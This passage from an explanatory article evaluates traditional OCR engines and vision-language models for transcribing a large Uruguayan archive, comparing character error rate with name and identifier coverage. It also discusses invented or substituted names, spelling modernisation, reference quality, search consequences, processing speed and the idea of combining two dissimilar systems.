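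The ranking changes a great deal when systems are judged by coverage instead of CER. PP-OCRv5 has the third-lowest CER of the 18 runs but the second-lowest coverage. Chandra-OCR 2, an OCR-specialised VLM, is twelfth on CER and second on coverage. Qwen 3.6 has the best coverage by a wide margin, but only without reasoning. With reasoning, it had the best median CER in July but lost about 40% of people's names, so an archive that chose by median CER would have chosen the wrong mode. Its pooled CER of 14.08% is well above its July mean of 11.17%, so it failed mostly on long pages.

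Identifiers are the one category in which traditional OCR does well. DocTR found 70.1% of them, more than any VLM except Qwen 3.6 without reasoning. Two systems from Baidu show the contrast most clearly. PaddleOCR-VL beat the traditional PP-OCRv5 on people, dates and places but found only 21.8% of identifiers, compared with 63.1% for PP-OCRv5. Context can help a model read a place name but is almost no help with the digits of a file number. Another possible cause is that the VLM left out or rearranged the lists and tables that contain many of the numbers.

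Mariño and colleagues also calculated a CER for the marked items alone, but it is less reliable than coverage. Qwen 3.6 has a CER of 17% on people's names, even though 85% of them appear exactly as printed. If all the errors were in the other 15%, those names would have a CER above 100%. Much of the error probably comes from lists that the model copied in a different order, which leaves the names intact but misaligns them with the reference.

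Coverage also misses some errors. It checks only whether the real names appear, so a copy with every real name and ten invented ones scores 100%. So does a copy that changes "Gómez denounced López" to "López denounced Gómez". When the score allows two edits per name (*k* = 2), docTR rises from thirteenth place to fourth, mostly because names with a missing accent now count, which is fair. But two edits also turn "Gómez" into "López", so the score counts a different person as found. It would be better to ignore accents and then require an exact match.

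### Counting errors by severity

Some researchers ask people or models to grade the errors. In *Judge a Book by Its Cover*, Gutteridge, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the errors in handwriting transcripts into minor and major ones. The table shows results for 107 short English documents, including major errors per document. A Microsoft OCR engine produced a first transcript, and two VLMs received the transcript, the page images or both.

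| Input to the VLM | Gemma-3-27B: CER | Major errors | GPT-4o: CER | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR transcript only | 2.93% | 3.17 | 1.21% | 1.86 |
| Page images only | 2.31% | 4.32 | 0.92% | 1.79 |
| Both | 1.78% | 2.66 | 0.72% | 1.21 |

Gemma had a lower CER with the images alone than with the transcript alone, but it made a third more major errors. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and the grader is a language model that could misjudge a plausible substitution. Still, the result shows in numbers what the Uruguayan examples show for single pages, that a transcription can have a low error rate and contain serious errors.

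A more direct measure would count text that the page doesn't support, including invented and substituted names. Suppose a page has 30 names, and the copy keeps 27 of them, replaces the other 3 and adds 2 more. Coverage is 27 out of 30, or 90%. The copy has 32 names, of which 27 are real, so precision is 84% and 5 names are unsupported. The number of unsupported names is often the most important of these figures. The product-code test by Lee and colleagues already penalised false codes as well as missed ones, but a program can find codes by their fixed format. With names, someone first has to find every one in the output, by hand or with software that makes its own mistakes.

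Recording where each word appears on the page could reduce that work. Li and colleagues list weak links between text and position as a limit of generative systems. OvisOCR3 can return a box around each word, so a checker could go straight to the place where a name supposedly appears. A model can draw a box around the wrong thing, but a person would quickly see the mistake.

The share of lines without any error is a simpler measure, and an archive can use it to work out how many lines a proofreader would have to change. In the comparison by Karamolegkou and colleagues, Kraken copied about twice as many Greek lines perfectly as LightOnOCR-1B, although the two had the same CER. But a line with one missing accent counts the same as a line with a false name, so this rate doesn't measure how harmful the errors are.

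### Old spelling and human copyists

Misspellings in a typed report are accidents, but an unusual spelling in older handwriting may have been normal at the time. Eighteenth-century English writers often wrote "shew" and "publick". A model that writes "show" and "public" makes only one edit per word and makes the text easier to read, but it removes evidence of earlier spelling that matters to a historian of the language. Mariño and colleagues cite analyses of other historical collections in which VLMs made spelling changes like these while achieving a low edit distance.

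A modernised spelling can be detected only if the reference transcription kept the old one. For one of their collections, minutes and letters from a British charity dating mostly from 1889 to 1938, Gutteridge and colleagues had a single annotator correct a first draft by GPT-4o. The annotator changed every document to some degree, but anyone correcting a fluent draft can overlook a modernised word, and GPT-4o's mistake would then be scored as correct.

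For *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition*, Greif, Griesshaber and Greif (2025) transcribed 30 pages of German city directories by hand and corrected the result several times, which shows how much work a dependable reference transcription takes. Two careful people can also disagree without either making a mistake, for example when one expands an abbreviation that the other keeps, or reads a faint mark as a comma.

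These differences limit what we can learn from a very low CER. If a reference had errors in 0.5% of its characters (an invented figure), a perfect transcription of the page would score 0.5%, and the difference between systems at 0.7% and 0.9% would mean little. An archive can estimate this limit by having two people transcribe the same sample pages and calculating the CER of one transcription against the other. It should also decide in advance whether to keep old spellings and abbreviations, because otherwise the two people and the models will follow different rules.

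Human copyists have long normalised spelling and skipped lines, but they can leave a gap for a surname they can't read if told to. The VLMs that transcribed the Uruguayan pages were given the same instruction and often wrote a name anyway.

### Searching and citing the copies

Most people will use a transcript of this archive by searching it, and exact coverage is a fair estimate of how much an exact search would find. A search for a person would miss about 15% of the mentions in the 175 pages with Qwen 3.6, 47% with docTR and 67% with PP-OCRv5. A search that ignores accents should recover many of docTR's misses, but it can't recover a name that a VLM has replaced with another.

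If the rest of the archive resembled the sample, 3 million pages would contain about 90 million names, dates and other items. Even Qwen 3.6, which had the best result, would lose or change 13 million of them. This is a rough figure because the sample leaves out sensitive pages.

When a transcription replaces one name with another, a search for the real person finds nothing, and a search for the other person returns a report that never mentioned them. Someone who gets the false result can open the scan and see the error, but someone who gets no result has no reason to open it. Families and courts use the archive to find out what happened to people, so a missing page may do more harm than a false result, although a false result could attach a stranger's name to an accusation.

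Errors spread further when no one looks at the scan. A program that counts how often an official appears, draws a network of who met whom, or feeds passages to a chatbot will treat an invented name like any other. *When Low CER is Not Enough* cites earlier research in which errors in key names harmed retrieval far more than their small effect on CER would suggest. That research mostly used traditional OCR, whose errors tend to produce odd strings that match nothing. It is still unclear how fluent substitutions affect the same programs.

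A historian or lawyer who quotes from the archive needs the image in any case, because the transcript is only a way to find it. Archives should link every transcript to its scan and record which model and prompt produced the text so they can redo the transcription later.

Speed also affects the choice. Qwen 3.6 took 53.9 seconds per page in the tests by Mariño and colleagues, and docTR took 0.57. At those speeds, one machine would need about five years to process 3 million pages with Qwen and about 20 days with docTR.

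### Comparing two unlike systems

The Berrutti researchers suggest combining several systems, because traditional OCR and VLMs may fail in different places. They say this needs more experiments, but their examples support the idea. DocTR kept "avejas" where a VLM corrected it. DocTR is also unlikely to add a name to a list, and it would still transcribe a passage that the VLM skipped. Each of the four failures would therefore show up as a disagreement between the two transcripts.

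Comparing two systems' transcriptions works only if the systems are different in kind. Four different VLMs transcribed a blank page as the same sentence about a fox, so agreement between VLMs is weak evidence that a transcription is correct. A traditional recogniser also slightly favours likely text, and both it and a VLM can misread a badly faded word, but they are less likely to make the same fluent mistake.

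One option is to give a VLM a conventional transcript along with the image and let it produce the final text. In tests by Gutteridge and colleagues, this cut GPT-4o's major errors from 1.79 to 1.21 per document. For the city directories, Greif and colleagues report a CER below 1% when a VLM corrects a conventional transcript against the image. They argue that this reduces the task to finding mismatches, so the model has less need to guess. But the VLM still makes the final decision, and when it replaces a correct reading with a wrong one, nothing in the output marks the error.

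The other option is to show the disagreements to a person. Comparing whole pages would produce too many, because DocTR gets about 83 of 330 words wrong on a typical page and Qwen 3.6 about 18. A proofreader might face a hundred differences per page, most of them missing accents. Comparing only names, dates and identifiers, and ignoring accents, would leave about a dozen. A person could check that many for a few hundred important documents, but not for 3 million pages.

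For the full archive, the search engine could index both transcripts and return a page if either contains the name. Qwen 3.6 misses 15% of people's names and docTR misses 47%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss only 7%. The true figure would be higher, because the worst pages are hard for both. The search engine would label results found in only one transcript so that readers know to check the scan. Many of these results would be correct, since docTR misses almost half of the real names, but they should also include nearly all the invented ones. Running docTR as well would add about 1% to Qwen's running time.
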